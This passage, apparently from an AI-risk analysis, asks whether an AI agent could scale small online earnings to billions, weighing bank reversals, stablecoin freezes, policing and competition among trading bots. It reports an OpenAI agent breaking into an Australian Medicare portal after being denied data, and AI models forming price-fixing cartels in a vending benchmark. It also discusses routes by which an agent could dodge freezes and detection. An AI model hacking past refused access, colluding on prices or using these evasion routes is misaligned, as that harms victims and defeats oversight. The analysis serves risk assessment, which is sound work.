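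If each money mule brings in $8,100, an agent needs seven mules a year to make $52,000 and about 1.2 million a year to make $10 billion. An agent's success in recruiting seven is little evidence that it could recruit 1.2 million, and each mule has a grievance and could testify.

Banks stopped or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million involved in five thefts from small organizations that Florêncio and Herley list. A journalist had reported these cases, so they may not be typical.

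The argument dates from 2011 and covers only password theft from American consumers. Thieves now often persuade victims to send the money themselves, and banks can't reverse cryptocurrency transfers. An agent might also recruit mules by holding thousands of conversations at once. Stolen money has probably become easier to move since then, but a thief who wants to spend it in ordinary shops or on rented computers usually still has to get it past somebody who can refuse it.

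### Freezing cryptocurrency

Marino and Juels (2026) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that agents with cryptocurrency would be unusually hard to stop. They write that no one can freeze blockchain accounts or halt or reverse transactions, so authorities have to act where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

Bitcoin is generally hard to freeze, but stablecoins, which are tokens whose issuers try to keep them worth one dollar, are easier. The issuer can usually block an address, which stops the tokens there from moving. Tether, the largest issuer, said in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion of its tokens over links to crime, most of it since 2023. Circle, the second largest, froze about $109 million between 2023 and 2025, according to the compliance firm AMLBot.

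Tether can freeze funds in less than an hour, but software is fast enough to move them before then. Tether used to publish a freeze request on the blockchain before carrying it out, and AMLBot found one case with a gap of 44 minutes. AMLBot estimated that owners moved about $78 million out during such gaps.

Although the frozen sums are large for any one thief, they are small compared with crime as a whole. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis estimates that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, much of it linked to sanctioned states. Tether's freezes over all years total less than 3% of that.

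An agent could hold bitcoin instead, but authorities can seize bitcoin if they obtain the keys, as the United States did in 2025 with about $15 billion linked to the Prince Group. An agent holding billions would also have to sell some of it to use it, and Marino and Juels point out that exchanges can check identities and stop suspicious transfers. They also list ways around these checks, including using exchanges in countries that barely regulate them.

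### DarkSide and LockBit

Ransomware is a good test of whether the response grows with the size of the crime. Attackers encrypt an organization's files and demand payment, usually in cryptocurrency, to unlock them.

In May 2021 a group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Colonial shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the company paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. Within a week, DarkSide told its partners that it had lost its servers and some of its money and was closing. A month after the attack, the Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin. No government publicly claimed to have seized the servers, and some researchers suspected that DarkSide had made up the story to keep its partners' share.

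DarkSide had operated for about nine months before this and had collected roughly $90 million, according to the analysis firm Elliptic. The Colonial ransom wasn't especially large. The insurer CNA Financial had reportedly paid another group $40 million two months earlier, and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. The petrol queues prompted the response to DarkSide much more than the money did. DarkSide seems to have understood this, because it quickly announced that it would vet its partners' targets to avoid consequences for society.

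The response ended the group's brand within a week, but researchers think members went on to run BlackMatter and then ALPHV. BlackMatter appeared that summer and closed in November, citing pressure from the authorities. In 2024 ALPHV collected $22 million after an attack that disrupted payments across American health care.

The police operation against LockBit took much longer and did more damage. European authorities opened a joint case in April 2022. In February 2024, the British police and their partners seized 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and posted announcements on LockBit's website. LockBit had a new site running within days. In May, the authorities named and sanctioned a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as its leader, which made it risky for victims to pay him. Chainalysis estimates that LockBit's income fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024. Khoroshev remained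 free in Russia, and a new version of LockBit appeared in September 2025.

Chainalysis's estimates for all ransomware groups together are roughly as follows.

| Year | Ransomware payments |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $1 billion |
| 2022 | $650 million |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $890 million |
| 2025 | $820 million |

Payments reached a record two years after Colonial, so the response to DarkSide had no lasting effect on the total. They fell by 29% in the year of the LockBit operation and have not recovered, even though the groups claimed about 50% more victims in 2025. Police action explains only part of the decline, since companies have also got better at restoring their files and refusing to pay. Estimates of payments also tend to rise later, as investigators identify more addresses.

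Total ransomware revenue has stayed near $1 billion a year for five years. A single agent making $10 billion a year from ransomware would collect about 12 times as much as all groups combined did in 2025, and governments seem very unlikely to treat it as they treat the current groups.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

Governments have also begun responding to AI agents. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics after being denied some of the data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

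OpenAI learned of the breach in August, during a review that followed attacks by its models on Hugging Face and other platforms. It told the government on September 10 by writing to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

The agent gained no money, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor, but the government still set up a taskforce, ordered a forensic investigation and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the Home Affairs department also ordered a check of systems across government, due by March 2027, for weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. If departments fix the weaknesses they find, later agents will face harder targets because of this incident.

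In November the Australian government proposed an AI safety regulator with power to impose large penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the planned duties of AI companies, which include controlling security, allowing independent evaluations and reporting incidents quickly. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that companies now decide for themselves whether to report such a breach, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

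Some of this would have happened anyway. In July, before OpenAI knew of the breach, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton had announced national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests*. None of the new duties is law yet. A parliamentary committee's final report made 46 more recommendations, but Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that they change nothing by themselves, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

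No one has faced charges. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The computer scientist Toby Walsh said in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) that Australia would prosecute humans who hacked like this. The government is considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

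The case is also easy for the authorities, because OpenAI is a known company that came forward and wants to do business in Australia. A regulator can fine OpenAI, but it would have much less leverage over an agent if nobody knew who was running it.

### Identity checks for agents

Identity rules mostly apply to the person or company that opens an account, and they vary widely between services.

Banks have the strictest checks, which were among the hardest tasks for models in RepliBench. A July 2025 US law, which takes effect by January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to follow anti-money-laundering rules and to be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. From July 2027, the European Union will ban cryptocurrency companies from keeping anonymous accounts.

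Cloud providers check customers' identities less strictly than banks do. They usually ask for a working payment card, and some accept cryptocurrency. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but two years later it had not made the rule final.

Agents are also getting their own payment systems. Marino and Juels describe x402, a standard that lets websites charge an agent in stablecoins for each request. An agent can get an address to hold the coins just by generating a pair of cryptographic keys. There are hardly any rules yet for purchases by agents. In July 2026, Australia's Attorney-General's Department included such purchases among the consumer risks for which the government would examine legal options. For now, an agent can pay for small services without proving who is behind it, but it would struggle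 to open a business bank account without that proof.

### Where the response begins

Most small thefts provoke no response. Florêncio and Herley describe prosecution for password theft as extremely rare. In 2024 the FBI's internet crime center received about 860,000 complaints, with an average loss of roughly $19,000. Its recovery team tried to stop the money in 3,020 cases, or one complaint in 285, with an average of about $281,000 at stake. The team froze two thirds of that money. For international transfers, the FBI's published criteria have included a minimum of $50,000 and a report within 72 hours.

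Money stolen in a large theft isn't always recovered. Two months after North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, only about 4% of it was frozen. The fourth premise can be true for a very large thief if a government shelters criminals or ignores requests from abroad. Levchenko and colleagues note that even the spam sellers' trade may have been legal in the countries where their banks were.

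An agent could try to avoid attention by keeping each theft small, but making $10 billion in a year would take 10 million thefts of $1,000. That is nearly 12 times the number of complaints of all kinds that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2024. Even if most victims did not report the thefts, investigators would have many similar cases to connect.

Suppose an agent's yearly income starts at $52,000 and doubles every four months. Nobody responds until its income reaches $100 million a year, which takes more than three and a half years. From then on, there is a 10% chance each month that someone shuts the agent down. Reaching $10 billion a year takes another 27 months, and the agent's chance of lasting that long is about 6%. Data from the first three and a half years would show no sign of this risk.

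The $100 million figure is invented, and the real threshold surely varies between countries and between crimes. It may not be an amount of money. DarkSide collected tens of millions of dollars before it disrupted petrol supplies, while the agent in the Medicare portal took nothing and still set off a national review. An agent that chose its victims carefully could probably grow for longer than DarkSide did. To take $10 billion a year, though, it would need many victims or very rich ones, and it would be hard to find enough whose losses governments would ignore.

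## Competition from other agents

The fifth premise is that rivals do not take the gains first. An agent can find a deep market, attract no hostile attention, and still earn little because someone else takes the money before it does. Rivals include people, companies, other AI systems, and defenders, who remove the gain before anyone can take it. In the SCONE-bench study, agents found two new flaws, and a thief soon got to one and a volunteer rescuer to the other.

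If an agent makes its $1,000 a week with a commercial AI model and a few ordinary tools, anyone who pays for the same model can try the same thing. A test with one agent measures what it can earn alone, which is weak evidence of what each agent would earn if ten thousand tried at once.

### A contest for one prize

Economists often use a contest that Gordon Tullock described in 1980. Several rivals spend money to win a prize worth *R*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a rival spends *x* and everyone together spends *S*, that rival expects to net

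*R* × *x*/*S* − *x*

Another dollar of spending improves the rival's chances, but by less and less. It stops being worthwhile when *R*(*S* − *x*)/*S*² = 1. With *n* equal rivals, *S* is *nx*, so each spends *R*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Each wins *R*/*n* on average, and after subtracting its spending it nets

*R*/*n*²

For a prize of $1 million, the results are as follows.

| Equal rivals | Each spends | Each wins, on average | Each nets | All of them net |
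|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | $10,000 |

A single agent with no rivals could keep nearly all of the $1 million because it would spend almost nothing to win it. When ten agents compete, each wins a tenth of the time but nets only a hundredth of the prize on average, because together they spend $900,000 competing for it. Economists call this loss rent dissipation.

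The number of rivals depends on how much it costs to join. Suppose entering the contest costs a fixed $10,000, on top of whatever each rival then spends. Rivals keep joining until there are ten, when each earns $10,000 after its other spending, just enough to cover entry. If cheaper AI cuts the entry cost to $100, the number of rivals rises to a hundred. So an improvement that makes entry easier can reduce what each agent earns if every agent gets it.

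The model assumes a fixed prize and equally capable rivals who don't agree to limit their efforts. It fits trading and theft better than selling a product, because competing sellers can increase the amount customers buy.

### Trading bots on Ethereum

Competition among bots that trade on blockchains resembles Tullock's contest. A decentralized exchange is a program on a blockchain that lets people swap tokens, and its prices sometimes differ from those elsewhere. Anyone who notices can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) recorded how bots competed for these trades on Ethereum, where the transaction with the highest fee usually went first.

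In November 2018, someone apparently made a typing error and offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market price, which created a trade worth about $267. Two bots submitted 42 and 43 bids for it in about 13 seconds. The winner paid a fee of about $5, because the network processed a bid from the fifth second. The winner's last bid, eight seconds later, would have cost about $296, more than the trade was worth. The loser paid about $1.50 for its failed attempt.

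Across 138,948 trades, the median winning bot kept 65% of the revenue after fees, and most trades attracted no competing bids. When bots did bid against one another, the winner still kept most of the revenue on average. Tullock's contest predicts much more dissipation than this when there are more than a few rivals.

But the opportunities attracted competitors. Daian and colleagues ran a bot that captured 58% of the trades it tried for, and they estimated that such a bot could make $2,500 a day. They described the method in a blog post in August 2017. Other bots soon outcompeted theirs, and most of the profitable bots in their data started up shortly after the post. They also helped to release a tool that reduced the fees bots paid, and bots soon needed it just to compete.

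By 2023 the bots were keeping a smaller share. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) analyzed 577,264 trades of this kind by 855 bots. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is roughly the money that traders can make from the order of transactions on a blockchain.) The bots took in $37.8 million and kept $8.9 million, about 23%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%, which is the median for individual trades, and it probably overstates the bots' share because the data leave out failed attempts.

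Over the year, 11 of the busiest bots made roughly $370,000 each, while the 616 bots in the least successful group averaged about $130. An even split of the $8.9 million would have given each bot about $10,000. An agent that joined this market in 2023 was much more likely to end up in the least successful group than among those 11.

Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, estimated that 19 traders took in $233.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025 by trading between decentralized exchanges and ordinary ones such as Binance. They paid about 60% of it to block builders, the companies that assemble transactions into blocks and choose their order, and kept about $90 million. The three largest traders each kept less than $2 from a typical trade.

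The two largest traders each had ties to a block builder and sent it a large share of their revenue, so some of this money wasn't really lost. These ties seem to have been more valuable than a better trading program. A trader that Wu and colleagues call Kayle was minor until June 2024, when it began sending more business to a builder called Titan, and the two then grew together. By early 2025, only 11 of the 23 major traders were still active, and three of them took about 90% of the revenue.

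### The race for speed in stock markets

High-speed trading firms have long competed for similar opportunities in stock markets. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examined brief gaps between the prices of two investments that track the S&P 500 share index. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but exploiting one remained just as profitable, according to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*. Because the gaps closed sooner, a program that was fast enough in 2005 would have won very little by 2011.

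Budish and colleagues blame the race for speed on exchanges handling orders one at a time. Somebody is always first, even if every firm sees the same news at the same moment and owns the same equipment, so it is worth paying to be slightly faster than everyone else. They proposed that exchanges collect orders and process them together, for example every tenth of a second.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studied races between traders to make the same trade, using every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015. These messages include failed attempts, which ordinary market data omit, so they can be used to identify the losers of a race as well as the winner. The study found about 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies. The winner most often beat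 the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race was worth about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races.

An AI model that takes seconds to answer is too slow to compete in these races itself. It would have to write a fast program and run it on a machine next to the exchange, with the fastest available connections to other markets. An agent with enough money could buy all this, but the six firms already have it.

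Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. An agent that won every race and paid nothing for its equipment would make only half of the $10 billion a year at the bottom of the civilization-relevant range. The estimate excludes similar races in currencies, bonds and futures, so the total is larger. But an agent would have to win most of these races against firms that have spent decades preparing.

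### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade shares in the outcomes of future events. A "yes" share pays $1 if the outcome happens, and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. Traders can profit from inconsistent prices, which is called arbitrage. For example, if an election has three candidates and the "yes" shares cost 30, 30 and 35 cents, someone can buy one of each for 95 cents and be certain of getting $1 back.

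Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. The most successful account, whose activity looked automated, made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions. That is nearly $39,000 a week, far more than the hypothetical agent makes. The tenth most successful account made about $384,000.

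The $39.6 million probably greatly overstates riskless profit. Saguillo and colleagues counted purchases as one arbitrage if a trader made them within about an hour of each other, even if the trader left out unlikely outcomes. Someone who buys one side of a bet and then the other side forty minutes later may have guessed correctly which way the price would move.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used a much stricter definition. They counted a profit only if the trader assembled a complete set of shares within ten minutes, or bought shares and converted them through Polymarket's conversion tool within about ten seconds. They also excluded trades between the "yes" and "no" shares of a single outcome, because both come from the same list of orders. They found $291,424 in profit for the same year, less than 1% of the earlier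 estimate of $39.6 million. Their method will have missed some real arbitrage by slower traders, but the gap is so large that the earlier estimate is poor evidence of what a careful bot could earn.

Competition also seems to have reduced the profit on each conversion. The median profit was about $1 until July 2024, around $0.20 from late 2024 through 2025, and about $0.08 by early 2026. More conversions also lost money over this period. Gebele and colleagues caution that the kinds of markets changed too. To make $1,000 a week, an agent needs 1,000 conversions at $1 each, but 12,500 at $0.08.

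Many price gaps remain, but most are inconvenient to exploit. Polymarket's tool converts "no" shares into cash and "yes" shares, but not the other way round. In a sample from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found only 36 profitable gaps that the tool can exploit, compared with 2,098 of the opposite kind. To profit from one of the latter, a trader usually has to hold the shares until the event is over, which can tie up money for months. The many gaps a newcomer would find are therefore not evidence that other traders have overlooked easy money.

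A more intelligent agent might instead look for gaps that are harder to understand, such as when prices in a market on who wins an election contradict those in a market on the winning margin. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to search for related markets on the 2024 US election and found 13 pairs. Traders had made only about $95,000 from them in total. There may be more money in connections that nobody has noticed, but the ones in the study earned traders far less than simple arbitrage did.

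### AI agents against one another

In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Vending-Bench 2, AI models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another.

Some of the models tried to avoid a price war by fixing prices. Futurism reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" It also directed its competitors to expensive suppliers.

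A later cartel was less stable. In a test that Andon Labs published in the summer of 2026, three models paid $1.50 for each drink, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. The cut reduced Sol's margin on each drink from 65 cents to 64, and it could have tripled Sol's sales if every customer had bought from the cheapest machine. Claude Opus 5 still finished with more money than Sol, as Vending Times reports.

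*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes similar behavior in simulated auctions. AI sellers proposed minimum prices to one another, and one insisted on taking turns to make sales. Price fixing lets rivals keep money they would otherwise lose by competing. However, it is illegal for businesses in most countries, and high prices attract new sellers who are not part of the agreement.

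In October 2025, the research lab nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies in the first season of its Alpha Arena contest. After about two weeks, Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek had $10,489, while the other four had lost between 42% and 59% of their money, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The six models' combined balance fell from $60,000 to about $42,300.

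In the next season, which ended in December 2025, the models traded technology shares. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that the winner, Grok 4.20, gained 12% on average and made money in all four of the season's competitions. Every other model lost money, according to 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026), so no model made a profit in both seasons.

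Two weeks of trading is far too short to separate skill from luck. At one point in the first season, DeepSeek was well ahead of where it finished. The models also traded some of the most popular assets in the world, where they competed with professional firms as well as one another. Alpha Arena is therefore weak evidence that AI models trade badly in general, but it suggests that the models available in late 2025 had no reliable advantage in heavily traded markets. Qwen's 22% gain would be a poor basis for predicting what it could do with $1 billion.

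### How long a lead lasts

The case for rivals taking everything is much weaker if one agent is better than the rest. In Tullock's contest, let each rival have its own cost *c* for a unit of effort, and let *C* be the sum of all these costs. A rival's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 − *c*(*n* − 1)/*C*

and it nets *Rp*². With ten equal rivals and a $1 million prize, each nets $10,000. If one of them has costs 10% below the others', it nets about $33,000. If its costs are half the others', it nets about $277,000, and each of the other nine nets less than $3,000. A modest advantage can therefore be worth a great deal.

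Sarenche and Liu found a similar effect when they simulated auctions among 20 trading bots, with the best bot taking nearly all the profit. That bot detected 98% of the opportunities and typically spent 10% of each one's value on carrying out the trade. The next nine bots detected 55% and spent about 30%.

Leads can also last, but keeping one takes continual work. The two largest traders in the study by Wu and colleagues took more than half of the revenue throughout the 19 months. But some of the leading bots in *Flash Boys 2.0* disappeared after failing to update their methods.

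Leads between AI models tend to be short. The best models that anyone can download are some months behind the best commercial ones. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, and an agent running on one of those would have an advantage. Grok 4.20, for example, was still undisclosed when it competed in Alpha Arena. An agent running on a model that anyone can rent has no advantage over the model's other customers unless it has better tools, data or connections.

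A lead of a few months can matter a lot for a particular task. On EVMbench, the test of attacks on smart contracts, the share of flaws that the best model could exploit roughly doubled in about six months. Someone with the better model six months early could have taken money that nobody else could reach, although defenders with early access could have fixed the flaws first.

Six months is little time to grow from a small start, though. To turn $50,000 into $9.6 billion in six months, an agent would have to double its money about every ten days. If it grew 10% a week, it would have only about $600,000 by the time its rivals caught up. A short lead is worth much more to an owner who already has billions to invest, or to a company that keeps its lead by developing each new model before anyone else.

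### Copies that cooperate

Copies of one agent don't have to compete with one another. If all ten rivals in Tullock's contest are copies with the same owner, they can send one copy to collect the prize and spend almost nothing. This is an advantage over ten separate companies, which would have to negotiate a cartel and then worry about a member undercutting the agreed price.

But cooperation among only some of the rivals can leave those who cooperate worse off. Suppose two of the ten join forces and act as one. Each of the nine contestants then nets about $12,300, so the pair shares $12,300 instead of the $20,000 its members would have made separately. The other eight gain because the pair spends less than its members did before. Joining forces is profitable only if at least eight of the ten do it. If exactly eight do, the group nets about $111,000 instead of $80,000.

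Copies don't necessarily help in the blockchain auctions either. Sarenche and Liu prove that, under fairly general assumptions about how traders bid, nobody can gain by submitting extra copies of their own bid, because only the highest bid wins.

Copies of a model with different owners may not cooperate. If ten thousand people each tell the same model to make them as much money as possible, its copies will be working for competing customers. The copies are also likely to notice the same opportunities at about the same time, which makes the competition worse.

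## Actors that grew from small digital sums to billions

Thin markets, detection and competition keep most people who make a little money online from making much more, but a few actors have gone on to make billions. They include the anonymous inventor of bitcoin, North Korea's state hackers, and the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that American prosecutors accuse of running online scams from forced-labor compounds. Two lawful companies, Anthropic and Tether, have also made billions. Tether issues the largest stablecoin.

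| Actor | Start | Later sum | Time | Limit it met | What it needed besides digital skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satoshi Nakamoto | A few computers (2009) | $62 billion in bitcoin, at the last price | 17 years | Market depth, if the coins are ever for sale | Millions of people who want bitcoin |
| North Korean hackers | $29 million a year (2017) | $7.4 billion a year (2026), before freezes | 9 years | Freezes and seizures | A state that trains and shelters them |
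| Prince Group | An internet café | $3.5 billion in bitcoin (2020) | About 10 years | Another thief, then governments | Forced labor, bribes, money launderers |
| Anthropic | $124 million from investors (2021) | $33 billion of revenue in nine months (2026) | 5 years | Competition from other AI companies | Investors, contracts, customers' trust |
| Tether | $10 million of tokens (2017) | $13 billion of profit (2024) | 8 years | Banks and regulators | Customers' deposits, high interest rates |

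The later sums in bitcoin are holdings, and the rest are flows.

### Satoshi Nakamoto's bitcoin

Satoshi Nakamoto is the name used by whoever launched bitcoin in January 2009. The system pays new coins to miners, whose computers compete to add the next block of transactions to the ledger. Each block then earned 50 bitcoin, and so few people mined that Satoshi could win a large share of the blocks with ordinary computers.

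The usual estimate of a million bitcoin comes from the computer scientist Sergio Demian Lerner. In 2013 he noticed that many early blocks share a numerical pattern, which suggests that one miner made them, and he later estimated that miner's total at about 1.1 million. BitMEX Research, part of a cryptocurrency exchange, checked the evidence in 2018, thought it weaker than most people assumed, and estimated 600,000 to 700,000. The miner was probably Satoshi, though nobody has proved it, and almost none of the coins have moved.

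The first published exchange rate, in October 2009, was about 1,309 bitcoin to the dollar, so a million bitcoin would have cost $764. CoinLab's *US court forfeits $674K in crypto tied to investment scam* (2026) gives a price of $61,753 per bitcoin in late November 2026, which makes a million nominally worth about $62 billion. Satoshi stopped working on bitcoin in 2011 and did nothing to cause most of this increase. The coins gained value because other people came to want them, not because a method was repeated, enlarged or compounded.

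A sale in July 2025 gives some idea of what Satoshi's coins might fetch. The American firm Galaxy Digital sold more than 80,000 bitcoin, worth over $9 billion, for an investor who had held them since the early years. The price dipped by a few percent and soon recovered. Selling all of Satoshi's coins would take about twelve sales of that size. If bitcoin trades $30 billion a day and typically moves 3%, the square-root law implies that selling a million coins would lower the price by only about 4%. But that order would be twice the daily volume, and the law is doubtful for orders above a tenth of daily volume.

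The law also describes sellers whom nobody recognizes, but many people watch the early addresses. The first transfer would be news within minutes, and buyers would know that up to 5% of all bitcoin might follow. Some would suspect that a thief had the keys, or that someone had broken bitcoin's cryptography, and either suspicion could lower the price more than the sale itself. An exchange would also want to know who the seller was. The realizable value is zero if Satoshi has died or lost the keys. Otherwise, it is probably well below $62 billion for these reasons, though the Galaxy sale suggests that it is still many billions.

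Nobody could repeat this by mining bitcoin on a home computer today. Satoshi had almost no competition because bitcoin looked worthless then. Miners now compete for about 450 new bitcoin a day, worth around $10 billion a year at the November price, and they spend much of that on electricity and machines.

### North Korea's hackers

Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році*, a Ukrainian news report, gives yearly totals for the cryptocurrency North Korea has stolen. The figures up to 2025 come from Chainalysis and the last from TRM Labs, both of which trace stolen coins.

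| Year | Stolen |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $29 million |
| 2018 | $522 million |
| 2022 | $1.65 billion |
| 2023 | $661 million |
| 2024 | $1.3 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion |
| 2026, to October | $7.4 billion |

The yearly total grew about 250-fold in nine years, but one theft accounts for most of the growth. On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. Without that theft, the 2026 total would have been about $1 billion, less than in 2022, 2024 or 2025. The hackers took $643 million in the first half of 2026, according to the Thai report *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก* (RYT9). In July, a forecaster could reasonably have thought that the thefts had stopped growing.

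TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts 100 incidents since 2017, and five of them account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion. The other 95 average about $39 million. Most of the money therefore depends on how often North Korean hackers get into one of the few organizations that hold billions.

The February 2025 theft from Bybit began on the laptop of a software developer at another company, whose platform Bybit relied on. The hackers used the developer's credentials to take $1.46 billion (Fortune, 2026). Within a week, the FBI (2025) blamed a North Korean group that it calls TraderTraitor and reported that the group was spreading the money over thousands of addresses. According to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, after two months investigators could still trace about 69% of the money and had lost track of 28%, while exchanges and issuers had frozen about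 4%.

The response to the Binance theft was much more effective. Tether froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). By November 23 the American government had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, about 46% of the total, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). The department announced in the same document a court action to forfeit $1.1 billion of the money.

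Comparing the 46% with Bybit's 4% exaggerates the improvement, because the Bybit hackers took mostly ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. The Binance hackers still had about $3.5 billion out of reach, more than twice the whole Bybit theft, despite a much stronger response.

The hackers have not yet spent most of this money. In late November, about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, and the hackers had sent $149 million in bitcoin for mixing, according to figures from the tracing company Elliptic in Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

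Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* think that TraderTraitor has only a dozen or so members. If they are right, theft on this scale needs skill far more than manpower, and AI agents are gaining skill quickly. The hackers already use AI. Finance.ua reports that they used it to impersonate Binance's managers and trick an employee into installing malicious software.

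But the dozen have a state's support. North Korea picks students who are good at mathematics and science and trains them for three to five years, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026). It can support a team through long periods without a big theft. It also doesn't arrest them, which probably matters most. TraderTraitor robbed Binance 20 months after the FBI publicly blamed it for the Bybit theft. An equally skilled gang in a country that cooperates with the FBI might well have been arrested before it could steal again.

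Even North Korea needs outsiders to convert cryptocurrency into cash. In some earlier thefts, its hackers laundered the proceeds through Chinese traders who deal in cryptocurrency privately, as the Justice Department's *United States Files Complaint to Forfeit 280 Cryptocurrency Accounts Tied to Hacks* describes.

An AI agent would not need protection from imprisonment, but police can seize the computers it runs on. In November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of cloud systems behind FaceStealer, a North Korean scheme that had taken more than $400 million in 18 months by exploiting people's trust in video calls. The hackers lost some equipment and can start again from home, but an agent whose only copy ran on those systems would have lost that copy and been unable to restart.

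The Binance theft was less than $10 billion, but The Korea Times notes that it equals 22% of North Korea's GDP in 2025. Even the unfrozen half could change what a state with an economy that size can do.

### The Prince Group

Chen Zhi began with a small internet café in Fujian, China. He moved to Cambodia in 2011, went into property and founded the Prince Group in 2015, according to VnExpress's Vietnamese report *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ*. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged him with conspiring to commit fraud and launder money. They also filed a forfeiture action for bitcoin then worth about $15 billion. The Justice Department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* calls it the department's largest ever.

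The Justice Department's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025), which sets out the government's case for keeping the coins, describes Prince as growing mainly by repeating the same operation. Prince allegedly built at least ten compounds, where trafficked workers befriended strangers online and talked them into fake investments. Two facilities used 1,250 phones to control 76,000 social media accounts. In 2022 an executive boasted that Prince had earned more than $30 million a day in 2018. That would be about $11 billion a year, just inside the civilization-relevant range.

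The boast of $30 million a day is hard to check. The complaint describes one network in Brooklyn that moved about $18 million from some 250 victims in roughly 15 months. Prince would have needed about 750 such networks to make $30 million a day.

For the whole industry, the complaint cites estimates that scam syndicates in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar take in $50 billion to $75 billion a year, with more than 350,000 workers. This is roughly $140,000 to $210,000 per worker a year, or $2,700 to $4,100 a week. If the estimates are anywhere near right, they are the strongest evidence for extrapolating from small sums, because the total comes from many workers who bring in an average of a few thousand dollars a week by methods that an AI agent could largely carry out.

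The money is revenue before costs, though, and it goes to many separate syndicates. The syndicates also need money launderers and officials who ignore their crimes, and an agent can't provide either by copying itself.

Prince does seem to have used its size to buy protection before that size drew a response, and a gang making $1,000 a week could not have afforded the same protection. The complaint alleges that Chen kept a ledger recording hundreds of millions of dollars in reimbursements for bribes and luxury purchases, and that executives paid officials to warn them of raids. One senior official received a yacht worth more than $3 million, and another received luxury watches and helped Chen get a diplomatic passport.

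Banks were not much of an obstacle either. One Prince company told an American bank to expect deposits of about $2 million a month, then received $28 million in February 2019. The bank later settled with regulators over alleged failures to monitor transactions.

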